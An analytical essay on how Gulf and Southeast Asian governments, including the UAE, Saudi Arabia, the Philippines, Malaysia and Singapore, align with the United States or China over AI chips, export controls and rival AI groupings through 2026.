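On 10 July the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE. The UAE government and approved companies no longer needed licences for advanced chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the change also covered military equipment, satellites and spacecraft. According to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), the UAE became the first Arab country in the favoured export category A:5.

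Commerce officials explained the decision in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). They cited the UAE's decades of cooperation against Iran, its investment in the United States, and its export controls. They also wrote that it had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign.

The new access is generous but selective:

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Expiry |
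|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None set |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies or win a new approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | None set |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | No, but officials intend to review its applications favourably | None set |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies not listed | No | Not applicable |

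Even approved buyers still need a licence for some uses, such as training models for a company based in China when the seller knows the models will serve military intelligence. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but never formally repealed it, and that Commerce now relies on its text to keep the licence requirement for other buyers in the UAE.

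The Emiratis' requests suggest that they wanted this deal for the technology, although the war clearly helped them get it, which seems to support the protection motive. Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly after the fighting began, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. They cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defence partner. The UAE's military help had thus become a way to get technology. The UAE also wanted the military equipment, so the two motives did not exclude each other.

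The expiry date gives Washington more leverage over the UAE. The Journal reported that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become a US company with mainly American owners. According to TNW, Bloomberg later described exploratory talks about selling a majority stake and said no final decision had been made. If the sale goes ahead, the UAE will have accepted foreign control of its leading AI company to keep buying chips. The government could instead buy chips through its own agencies, whose approval does not expire, but it would then lose the use of the company it built for the purpose.

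Critics in Washington have two main objections. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that helping against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Some Democrats have raised questions about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, which bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before Trump returned to office. The White House denies any conflict of interest, Helberg rejected the suggestion that the purchase explained the chip approvals, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. If private interests played a part, the approvals would be weaker evidence of what the two countries wanted from each other.

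### What had actually arrived by December 2026

| Stage | The UAE's position |
|---|---|
| Promised | A 5-gigawatt campus, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, and up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; purchases without a licence from July 2026 |
| Delivered | No published total for G42; Microsoft reported having the equivalent of 21,500 older A100 chips in the country by November 2025 |
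| Running | Microsoft's existing data centres; the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still only expected in late October 2026 |

The first phase is behind its original schedule. In December 2025, G42 expected to complete it in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By 26 October, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the target only as some time in 2026. A delay of a few months is not surprising, since the site is in a war zone.

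But the gap between promises and deliveries matters for judging motives. The UAE made most of its concessions in exchange for chips it did not yet have, so its government must have thought delivery fairly likely. In return, Washington has so far given mostly permissions, which it can revoke more easily than it can retrieve hardware.

American domestic politics could still slow deliveries. After Jensen Huang left as head of Nvidia in November 2026, some members of Congress renewed their push for stricter chip controls. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to how customers use the chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments, which should outlast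 any one executive.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. During the prince's visit to Washington that November, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Hours later, the US Commerce Department authorised 35,000 chips, less than 6 percent of the planned purchase. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced that they planned to begin deploying 27,000 processors by the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

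During the same visit, Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally and the two governments signed a defence agreement. The kingdom received chips and security commitments within a day or two of each other. It might have accepted conditions to get either one, and the timing does little to show which.

Saudi Arabia seems to have given up less than the UAE. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. In early 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, said it was running DeepSeek's model in a Saudi data centre, and Alat, a company owned by the sovereign wealth fund, completed a $2 billion investment in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Some of these ties might not have survived American pressure. Alat's chief executive had said in 2024 that the company would divest from China if the United States asked. This comes close to stating the access motive, because it suggests that Alat would keep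 its Chinese partners until they endangered something it wanted more.

Saudi Arabia kept more of its Chinese ties but still got the same first allocation as G42. The UAE pulled ahead only in July 2026, when it gained an export status that Saudi Arabia did not have. The UAE may have earned this status through its concessions on China or its help against Iran, and the United States gave weight to both in its explanation.

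### Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman

Qatar is a better example than the UAE of a state that aligned after danger rose. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the large American air base there, in June 2025, and Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha that September. Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration four months later. But by then it already had the protection it wanted, at least on paper, because Trump had signed an order on 1 October pledging to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. In December Qatar's new AI company and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion venture in AI infrastructure, which would need a great many chips. Access to chips is therefore a slightly better explanation for the signature than protection.

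Qatar has kept its other business with China, including 27-year contracts to supply natural gas. The Pax Silica declaration did not require it to give up any of this business.

Bahrain has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it signed the AI Opportunity Statement alongside Qatar and the UAE at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, as Middle East AI News reported. It would therefore probably receive the State Department's letter if officials ever send it, even though it has no membership to lose.

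Kuwait appears on neither side's published list of members. It hosts thousands of American soldiers, and in December 2025 it gave a Chinese state company a contract worth about $4 billion to finish a large port.

Oman became a founding member of WAICO in July 2026, a few months after the war began. Joining a Chinese-led organisation did not bring it closer to American protection, but Oman has kept better relations with Iran than its neighbours have and hosted talks between Washington and Tehran in 2025. It also sells most of its crude oil to China and has less money for giant data centres than the UAE or Qatar, so it would gain less from an American chip licence. But it has a free trade agreement with the United States and lets the US Navy use its ports. Oman is hedging, and so far it has not given up any of its arrangements with the United States by joining WAICO.

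The need for protection does not fully explain which of the six states align with the US on AI. All of them cooperate with the American military, but only Qatar and the UAE have signed the Pax Silica declaration. Bahrain has not signed, even though it hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet and Iran damaged an American data centre there. A Gulf state evidently does not need to join Washington's AI grouping to get American protection. The two that did join have both the money and a plan to build on a huge scale, which may also be why Washington invited them.

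### Money and energy as bargaining power

The Gulf is a poor fit for Walt's argument that weak states accommodate strong ones because they add little to any coalition. The UAE has about 11 million people and cannot make advanced chips, but American AI companies want its capital and electricity. In 2025 it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of its annual economic output, so the total probably includes money that Emirati funds would have invested in America anyway. The UAE has also committed to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

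This money gives American companies a stake in good relations. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If Washington cut off the UAE's chips, OpenAI could find it harder to raise money.

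Energy is a more limited asset for the UAE than it appears. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. The UAE can probably build that capacity faster than many American states could, but power plants, like data centres, are vulnerable to attack.

Gulf governments also gain from the possibility of turning to China. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that receives donations, has published the argument that China would quickly fill the gap if the United States rebuffed the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The threat was probably more useful before 2025. A government that has removed Chinese equipment and built its plans around Nvidia would lose years by switching, and American officials know this.

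Miller and Wright (2025), in *US-China AI Competition in the Arab Gulf*, describe the United States and China as competing through "technological statecraft". The United States has been the main guarantor of Gulf security for over four decades and uses military AI to bind its partners closer. China, the region's leading trading partner, uses AI to win them away. Miller and Wright argue that this competition has given the Gulf states more autonomy because they have more room to position themselves between the two powers.

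Their argument, published in September 2025, is a good account of the bargaining. Competition with China gave Washington a reason to offer the UAE so much, and Saudi Arabia has used that competition to keep partners on both sides. But the UAE's later record suggests that a state can lose autonomy as well as gain it. The same competition led American officials to insist on monitoring, a break with Chinese AI and perhaps American ownership of G42. The UAE has received larger and faster approvals, but despite the country's wealth, its main AI company still has no permanent one.

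### Which explanation fits the UAE best

The best explanation is that the UAE bandwagoned for access. It gave up Chinese AI suppliers when American technology was on offer, while its relations with Iran were improving and well before the war. It had earlier refused a similar demand over mobile networks when the reward was fighter jets. The American package also met the requirements for access to produce alignment, since China had no comparable supply of chips to sell and Washington attached political conditions.

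Protection is a more plausible motive than the dates alone suggest, because Iran was a threat long before 2026. A government can sign an AI deal in a calm year to secure support in a later crisis. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, the same month the two countries agreed their AI principles, and the July 2026 rule combined chips with weapons. Without fear of Iran, the UAE might have driven a harder bargain. Still, that fear explains why the UAE wants American friendship much better than it explains why G42 removed Huawei's equipment.

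The UAE still hedges outside AI. China remains its largest trading partner in non-oil goods, the two countries' air forces have trained together, and Huawei helped build the Emirati 5G networks. Washington objected to Huawei's role and the UAE kept the company anyway, so this is hedging even in the stricter sense.

Chinese models were harder to exclude than Chinese hardware. In September 2025, four months after the campus deal, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. In January 2026, the university replaced it with a version built on its own model. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. G42's use of a downloaded Chinese model does not necessarily contradict that statement.

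The UAE has therefore sided with the United States in AI but not in trade or telecommunications, and it can maintain this position only while Washington allows it. If Washington makes the next chip approval conditional on removing Huawei from the UAE's mobile networks, the UAE will face the same choice it faced in 2021, with much more to lose by refusing.

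## Southeast Asian governments

The eleven members of ASEAN face the same two AI leaders as the Gulf states, but they are much closer to China. Four of them dispute islands, reefs or waters with it. Of those four, only the Philippines has signed the Pax Silica declaration, so fear of China is apparently not enough to make a government join the American side in AI.

The region's other signatory is Singapore, which has no territorial dispute with China. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed the WAICO agreement at its founding in July 2026, according to 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later. Thailand and Timor-Leste have signed neither document.

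### The eleven members compared

| Country | AI grouping | Dispute with China | US defence treaty | Use of Nvidia chips | Chinese trade and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Pax Silica | Yes | Yes | Modest so far | Large trade; China Telecom part-owns a mobile operator |
| Singapore | Pax Silica; considering WAICO | No | No | Heavy | Large trade; a national model built on Alibaba's Qwen |
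| Vietnam | WAICO | Yes | No | Growing | Large trade; some Huawei and ZTE network equipment |
| Malaysia | WAICO | Yes | No | Heavy | Large trade; Chinese firms rent its data centres |
| Brunei | WAICO | Yes, but quiet | No | Little | A Chinese-owned oil refinery; little AI |
| Indonesia | WAICO | Overlapping claims at sea, though it denies having a dispute | No | Heavy from 2027, if plans hold | Large trade; Chinese firms rent its data centres |
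| Thailand | Neither | No | Yes | Growing | Large trade; TikTok is investing in data centres |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | WAICO | No | No | Little | Large trade; mostly Chinese technology and standards |
| Timor-Leste | Neither | No | No | Little | Some trade; little AI |

None of these columns predicts the signatures well. One of the four countries with a dispute joined Pax Silica, and so did one of the two with an American defence treaty. Singapore has neither a dispute nor a treaty. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) calls Singapore a longtime American security ally, and it lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, but the United States has not promised to defend it. Nvidia's chips matter a great deal to Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and two of the three joined the Chinese organisation.

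The poorest members' decisions to join are easier to explain. Lee, in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a Hudson Institute brief that Google sponsored, writes that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar attract little interest from firms in advanced economies and often lack the expertise to write their own policies. They tend to adopt Chinese technology and standards because they have few other options. Their governments probably had no serious American offer to turn down when they signed WAICO, so we can infer little from their signatures about how they would choose if they had one.

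### The Philippines

The Philippines fits Walt's theory better than any other country in the region. In September 1991, with the Soviet Union collapsing and China's navy still weak, its Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have kept American bases in the country. In 1995 the Philippines found that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which both countries claim. Three years later it signed an agreement allowing American troops to return for exercises. China took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and in 2014 the Philippines agreed to let American forces rotate through its own bases.

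Rodrigo Duterte broke this pattern when he became president of the Philippines in 2016. On a visit to Beijing, he announced his "separation" from the United States and secured promises of $24 billion in Chinese loans and investment, most of which never arrived. He also said the Philippines could not win a war with China, so he may have been acting out of fear as well as hope of gain. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., turned back to Washington and in 2023 gave American forces access to four more bases. China's claims were the same under both presidents, which suggests that a country's alignment depends on how its ruler responds to a threat as well as on the threat itself.

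Marcos had sided with the United States for protection three years before his government signed the Pax Silica declaration in April 2026. Cooperation on AI also promised investment and jobs. Factories in a planned industrial zone in New Clark City, north of Manila, would make semiconductors and process minerals. Philippine officials estimate that the zone could attract up to $70 billion in investment and create up to 200,000 jobs (Le, 2026, *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*). The country already exports a lot of semiconductors, but its factories mostly assemble, test and package them, which earns less than making them.

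Philippine leaders also have reason to look for new industries. More than 1.9 million Filipinos worked in call centres and other outsourced business services in 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*), and AI may do some of that work. Even by the government's highest estimate, the zone would create only about a tenth as many jobs.

The two governments have publicly disagreed about whose law would apply in the zone. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, then head of the state agency that owns the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippines had refused. A week later Jacob Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty. The State Department then declined to explain the difference between the two accounts.

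The agency now says the land will stay under Philippine jurisdiction and that foreign investors may only lease it. If Bingcang's account is right, the Philippines turned down its only treaty ally on a matter Washington cared about, while Chinese ships were harassing Philippine crews. This suggests that a state can depend on a protector and still bargain hard over an industrial zone, perhaps because it expects the protector to defend it for other reasons.

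Many Filipinos object to the zone on any terms. Le reports that at full capacity it would use 65 to 90 million litres of water a day and up to 3 gigawatts of electricity. Members of the Indigenous Aeta community say officials are already pressing them to leave ancestral land, while the agency says the project will displace no Indigenous communities. Opponents also fear that the zone would draw the country into a conflict between the United States and China. That fear is reasonable, since Iran hit Amazon data centres in March.

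About 6,000 people protested in Manila before President Trump's visit in November, and police detained at least 245, according to a Human Rights Watch estimate in Docot's *Marcos* (2026). The two presidents signed no agreement on the zone, but the protests may not have been the reason, since Marcos said the zone had not been on the agenda. Philippine trade officials still hoped to sign a framework by the end of the year, Smith reports, and opponents wanted the government to publish a draft first.

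Trump also announced a large trade deal during the visit, but Manila said nothing had been signed, according to Outlook India's *Trump Philippines Trade Deal* (2026). The White House separately announced a cloud partnership that includes modernising the Philippine defence cloud. This plan has received less attention than the zone but could matter more. If American companies run the computers that the Philippine armed forces rely on, the United States could cut off access to them, which would be a far more serious loss than a factory.

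The Gulf monarchies can sign such agreements without worrying much about protests or elections. Philippine presidents, however, serve a single six-year term, and Marcos's ends in 2028, probably before many factories in New Clark City could be running. An American company deciding whether to build there has to consider that his successor might be another Duterte.

### Malaysia

On 19 May 2025, Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that the country would run a national AI system on servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. She expected 3,000 units to be in place by 2026. Six days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, cited the announcement as proof that China was already exporting a full set of AI technology.

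Malaysia backed away almost at once. Teo's office withdrew her remarks, the trade ministry described the project as a private venture, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. It is unclear whether the government gave up a plan under American pressure or a minister had overstated what a company intended to do. The speed of the correction suggests officials were at least worried about Washington's reaction.

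That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Helping to enforce American export controls is better evidence of alignment than the Huawei episode, but the government was under pressure. American officials had drafted a rule to limit chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, and Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on Malaysian goods.

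Malaysia already had access to the chips and to the American market, so it was avoiding a loss, whereas the UAE made its concessions to get chips it had never had. The permits therefore look more like bandwagoning for safety, though the danger was economic. Malaysia may also have wanted the permits for its own reasons, since a reputation for smuggling could scare off investors in its data centres.

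Malaysia went further on 26 October 2025, when it signed a trade agreement with the United States. If Washington restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, the agreement commits Malaysia to adopt an equivalent restriction or agree on a timetable for one, to address a shared concern. The United States may also end the agreement if Malaysia makes a trade deal with a country that endangers essential American interests. China is the obvious candidate, though the text doesn't name it. Malaysian critics said the government had given away its sovereignty, while ministers stressed that the clause on import restrictions applied only to shared concerns.

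In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate. Five months later Malaysia became a founding member of WAICO. These events are consistent with a government that makes concessions under pressure and moves back towards neutrality when the pressure eases, but joining WAICO required so little that Malaysia might well have joined even with the tariffs in place.

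Malaysian officials describe their policy as neutral. According to Wong and colleagues, a former trade minister said this included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. In practice, Malaysia has far more Nvidia chips than Huawei ones. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese AI firms. Malaysia was earning money from both sides by renting American chips to Chinese customers.

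### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries over the internet. The US Commerce Department moved against this business on 16 November. The Financial Times had reported a year earlier that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*).

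The new rule requires data centres anywhere outside the United States to have a licence for their chips if they supply a company based in China with more than a set amount of computing power. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far too few to train a leading model. Anyone sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also needs a licence, because the department considers that these countries present an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (quoted in *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

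The list is an unusually direct test of whether joining Pax Silica protects a country's access to chips. Singapore, a founding signatory of the Pax Silica declaration, also signed the more demanding San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. One day later it was on the list with three WAICO members and a country in neither group. An earlier draft also covered Norway, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration, and South Africa, which had joined WAICO, according to 황, but officials dropped both countries.

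Washington evidently chose the countries because Chinese firms could rent chips there, regardless of which documents their governments had signed. Since the countries face a licence requirement rather than a ban, American officials could still approve applications from Singapore faster than those from Malaysia. Early approvals would show whether membership helps with licensing.

Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new country licences if they meet certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to its Malaysian data centres while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Over time, American firms may own more of the advanced chips in Malaysia and Chinese firms may rent fewer of them. Malaysia's computing would then become more aligned with the United States without its government deciding that it should.

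Malaysia had said four days before the rule came out that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of powerful chips. Its earlier permits, its trade agreement and this statement did not keep it off the list. Other governments now have reason to think that similar concessions are less likely to be rewarded. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across the region and to affect Malaysia especially. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that more restrictions could follow, because members of Congress wanted to add export controls to the annual defence bill.

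### Indonesia

Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement on the day WAICO was founded. Rifdah's report on the signing, *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), mentions no obligation or reward specific to Indonesia. The country had joined BRICS in January 2025, and China is its largest trading partner and a major investor in its nickel industry, so profit is enough to explain why Indonesia signed.

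Indonesia's largest planned AI project will use American technology. A 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam, near Singapore, is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first quarter of 2027. An Australian company, Firmus Technologies, will operate it, and Singapore-based DayOne is helping to develop it. Indonesia supplies the land and electricity. The campus would use more than three times as much power as the 35,000 chips that Washington first licensed for G42 in the UAE.

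G42 had to give up Chinese suppliers and accept American monitoring for its chips. There is no record of Indonesia making a comparable concession. Indonesia's role is close to a landlord's, and the companies involved chose Batam for commercial reasons. Hosting American chips on these terms does not align Indonesia with the United States, just as signing WAICO did not align it with China.

The project's ownership shows how hard it is to sort AI infrastructure into camps. DayOne began as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. Indonesian operators have also served Chinese customers directly. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the chips, and the arrangement appeared to be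 legal at the time.

The November 2026 rule may end this freedom. Firmus is Australian, so it does not qualify for the exemption for American companies and will probably need licences for any accelerators it has not yet delivered to Batam. Washington could attach conditions to those licences, such as a ban on Chinese customers, and Firmus could accept them without involving the Indonesian government. If American officials also demanded something from Indonesia itself, such as leaving WAICO or adopting export controls like Malaysia's, Indonesia's response would be a much better guide to its alignment than anything it has done so far.

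Indonesia's stake in the campus is limited, however. Most of the computing will serve companies abroad, and a data centre employs few people once it is built. Indonesia would lose investment and some tax revenue if the chips never came, but its hospitals and ministries would keep working. Washington therefore has less leverage over Indonesia than one would expect from the number of accelerators.

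### Singapore

Singapore has no enemy that Pax Silica would help it resist, so it more likely signed for the reward. The country makes around 10 percent of the world's chips and hosts data centres for Amazon and Google, according to *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025). Academics quoted there expected membership to give Singapore a voice in discussions of joint ventures, help it through supply shocks and keep it close to the newest technology. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) was more restrained, describing the summit as a discussion of collaboration and investment.

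In an answer to parliament on 9 September 2026, MDDI confirmed that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and said it would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives. Neither government has since announced that Singapore accepted, although some public lists already count it as a member. Singapore could in theory be WAICO's unidentified 38th member, but it is a founding member of Pax Silica, so it is very unlikely to have joined without attracting attention.

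The ministry also refused to treat the two groupings as alternatives. It said that one-to-one comparisons between initiatives were less meaningful than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner, and noted that it has a regular cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. This answer is convenient for a government that has not decided, but it is also consistent with how Singapore usually conducts foreign policy.

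Analysts quoted by 商傳媒 disagreed about what WAICO membership would bring Singapore. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said it could give Singapore more influence over AI standards if WAICO proved substantial and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thought it could provide technology that Singapore cannot develop alone and make the country less dependent on the United States. Others warned that Washington might retaliate with technology sanctions.

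The November rule requires Singapore's companies to apply to American officials for chip licences, even though Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. Singapore would therefore lose less by being expelled from the grouping than it might have expected, but American officials could now punish it by delaying the applications. A cautious government would wait to see how those officials handle the first applications before answering Beijing.

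Singapore's AI sector already mixes the two leaders' technology. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its SEA-LION language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Less than three weeks later, Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. Its firms mostly prefer Western and Japanese partners for critical infrastructure and other important uses, and according to Lee they work with Huawei and ZTE only in niche or research areas. Singapore seems to care less about where a technology comes from than about whether the technology can be replaced later, and an open-weight model is easier to replace than a mobile network.

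Singapore has taken some steps that help the United States. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had obtained servers by lying about where the equipment would end up. The servers probably contained Nvidia chips. Singapore was enforcing its own law, and its reputation as a trading centre was at stake, so the prosecutions are only modest evidence of alignment with the United States.

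### Vietnam and Thailand

Vietnam has more reason to fear China than almost any other member of WAICO. China invaded its northern provinces in 1979, and in 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands. The two countries still claim many of the same islands. A theory that states align against the nearest threat would predict that Vietnam joins Pax Silica.

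Vietnam has tried relying on a distant protector before. It signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in November 1978, three months before China invaded. Moscow sent supplies and warships but no troops, and it did not help Vietnam at Johnson South Reef, although Soviet ships were using the Vietnamese port of Cam Ranh Bay. Vietnam's defence policy now rules out military alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another. This experience supports Walt's point that a state is less likely to balance when it doubts that help would come.

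Vietnam has signed an agreement on AI cooperation, which presumably pleased China, but it resists China in other ways. Since 2021 it has dredged sand and coral to enlarge the reefs it holds in the Spratlys, and in 2023 it raised its relations with the United States to the same formal level as its relations with China. It makes more sense to judge Vietnam's alignment by the dredging than by the agreement, because dredging is more expensive and annoys Beijing.

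Vietnam's AI industry leans towards American hardware. FPT, a Vietnamese technology company with links to the state, uses Nvidia chips for its main computing centre and sells access through its own cloud service, according to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption*. Vietnam has passed the region's first AI law and requires companies to keep some data in the country. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Vietnamese operators had begun to award 5G contracts to Huawei and ZTE, after years of mostly avoiding them. Vietnam depends on American chips and buys Chinese network equipment, although it distrusts China and avoids American alliances.

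Thailand is the opposite case, because it has an American defence treaty but is not in Pax Silica. The treaty dates from 1954, when Thailand feared communist revolution. After Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, Vietnamese troops were on the Thai border, and China became one of Thailand's most useful partners against them. Thailand has no territorial dispute with China, and Thai officials can remember China as a protector.

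Domestic politics later brought Thailand and China closer. The United States cut some military aid after Thailand's 2014 coup, which China did not criticise. In 2017 the Thai government agreed to buy a Chinese submarine. The purchase fits Steven David's argument about rulers who worry most about their hold on power, although the Thai navy had wanted submarines for decades.

Thailand's absence from Pax Silica does not show that it rejected the United States, because Washington may never have invited it. Thailand also stayed out of WAICO, so avoiding both groupings could be a deliberate attempt at neutrality. It still uses technology from both sides. Thai companies buy Nvidia chips, and TikTok is spending billions of dollars on data centres there. Staying out of both groupings did not exempt Thailand in November, when it faced the same licence requirement as Malaysia.

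Thailand also has the region's best-known case of bandwagoning for safety. Japanese troops landed on its coast on 8 December 1941, and the government ordered a ceasefire within hours. No country could have rescued Thailand in time. The government then allied with Japan, declared war on Britain and the United States, and received parts of Burma and Malaya. As Japan began to lose, Thai leaders worked more and more closely with the Allies, and the country escaped the harsh treatment that other defeated states received. No AI leader has put a Southeast Asian government in comparable danger.

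### Whether to count signatures, chips or concessions

In several of these countries the signature points towards one leader and the technology towards the other.

| Country | Signature | Main AI technology | Costly steps on record | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | American | Mixed | Opened more bases to US forces; offered land for the zone | Balancing against China, with some hope of profit |
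| Singapore | American | American chips, some Chinese models | Prosecuted suspected chip fraud | Hedging, leaning American |
| Malaysia | Chinese | American chips | Chip permits; trade agreement with security clauses | Hedging, with concessions to the United States |
| Indonesia | Chinese | American chips, if Batam opens | None visible in AI | A customer and host of both sides |
| Vietnam | Chinese | American chips, some Chinese networks | Enlarged its reefs despite Chinese objections | Balancing against China outside AI |
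| Thailand | None | Mixed | None visible in AI | Neutral between the groupings |

Signing a document commits a government to little, and acquiring Nvidia chips is a commercial decision, so neither shows political alignment. Going by signatures would put Malaysia and Vietnam in China's camp, while going by chips would put almost the whole region in America's.

Judged by its concessions, Malaysia has aligned more closely with the United States on chip controls than Singapore has through its signature. But concessions can also be misleading, because they depend on what the leader has demanded. Washington pressed Malaysia because chips were passing through the country, but it had little reason to press Vietnam. Vietnam might have made similar concessions if American officials had asked for them.

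Chips are still a source of leverage. Malaysia's data centres would suffer if Nvidia stopped delivering them, regardless of what agreements its government had signed. A government can therefore be unaligned and still have very little room to refuse a later demand.

### A tradition of avoiding exclusive ties

Refusing to choose between great powers has a long history in the region. In 1948 Mohammad Hatta, Indonesia's vice-president, told its provisional parliament that the new country should row between two reefs, meaning the American and Soviet blocs. In 1971 the five original members of ASEAN declared that Southeast Asia should be a "Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality". Two of them had defence treaties with the United States, which the declaration did not end, so from the start the tradition allowed close ties that were not exclusive.

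ASEAN has carried its habit of engaging both powers into AI. Lee notes that it welcomed a Chinese initiative on AI governance and also adopted a joint statement on safe AI with the United States, although the two texts differ over how far to limit the power of the state. He argues that most governments in the region fear an irreversible commitment more than they fear China. In his view, they doubt that they can shape the future order, so they want to stay free to do well in whichever one emerges. Google has an interest in persuading Washington to promote American AI in Southeast Asia, but this part of Lee's argument fits what governments there have done.

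In its annual State of Southeast Asia survey, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks officials, academics, business people, journalists and others in the region whether ASEAN should choose the United States or China if it were forced to align with one. In 2023, 61 percent chose the United States. That share fell to just under 50 percent in 2024 and rose to 52 percent in 2025, when about 2,000 people took part.

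The regional average hides large differences between countries. More than 80 percent of Philippine respondents and more than 70 percent of Vietnamese respondents chose the United States in both 2024 and 2025, while more than 70 percent in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China. These answers match the Philippines' signature but not Vietnam's. Malaysia's answers are surprising because the country has a dispute with China and depends on American chips. Many Malaysians were angry about American support for Israel's war in Gaza, and that anger may explain their answers better than their views on technology do.

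The question also forces a choice that most respondents reject. When the institute asked how ASEAN should respond to pressure from the two powers, fewer than one in ten said it had to pick one. Most wanted ASEAN to strengthen its own unity or keep avoiding a choice. The respondents are not a random sample and do not make their countries' decisions, and the surveys predate both AI groupings. The results are still useful evidence that governments that decline to choose are doing what their own experts and officials want.

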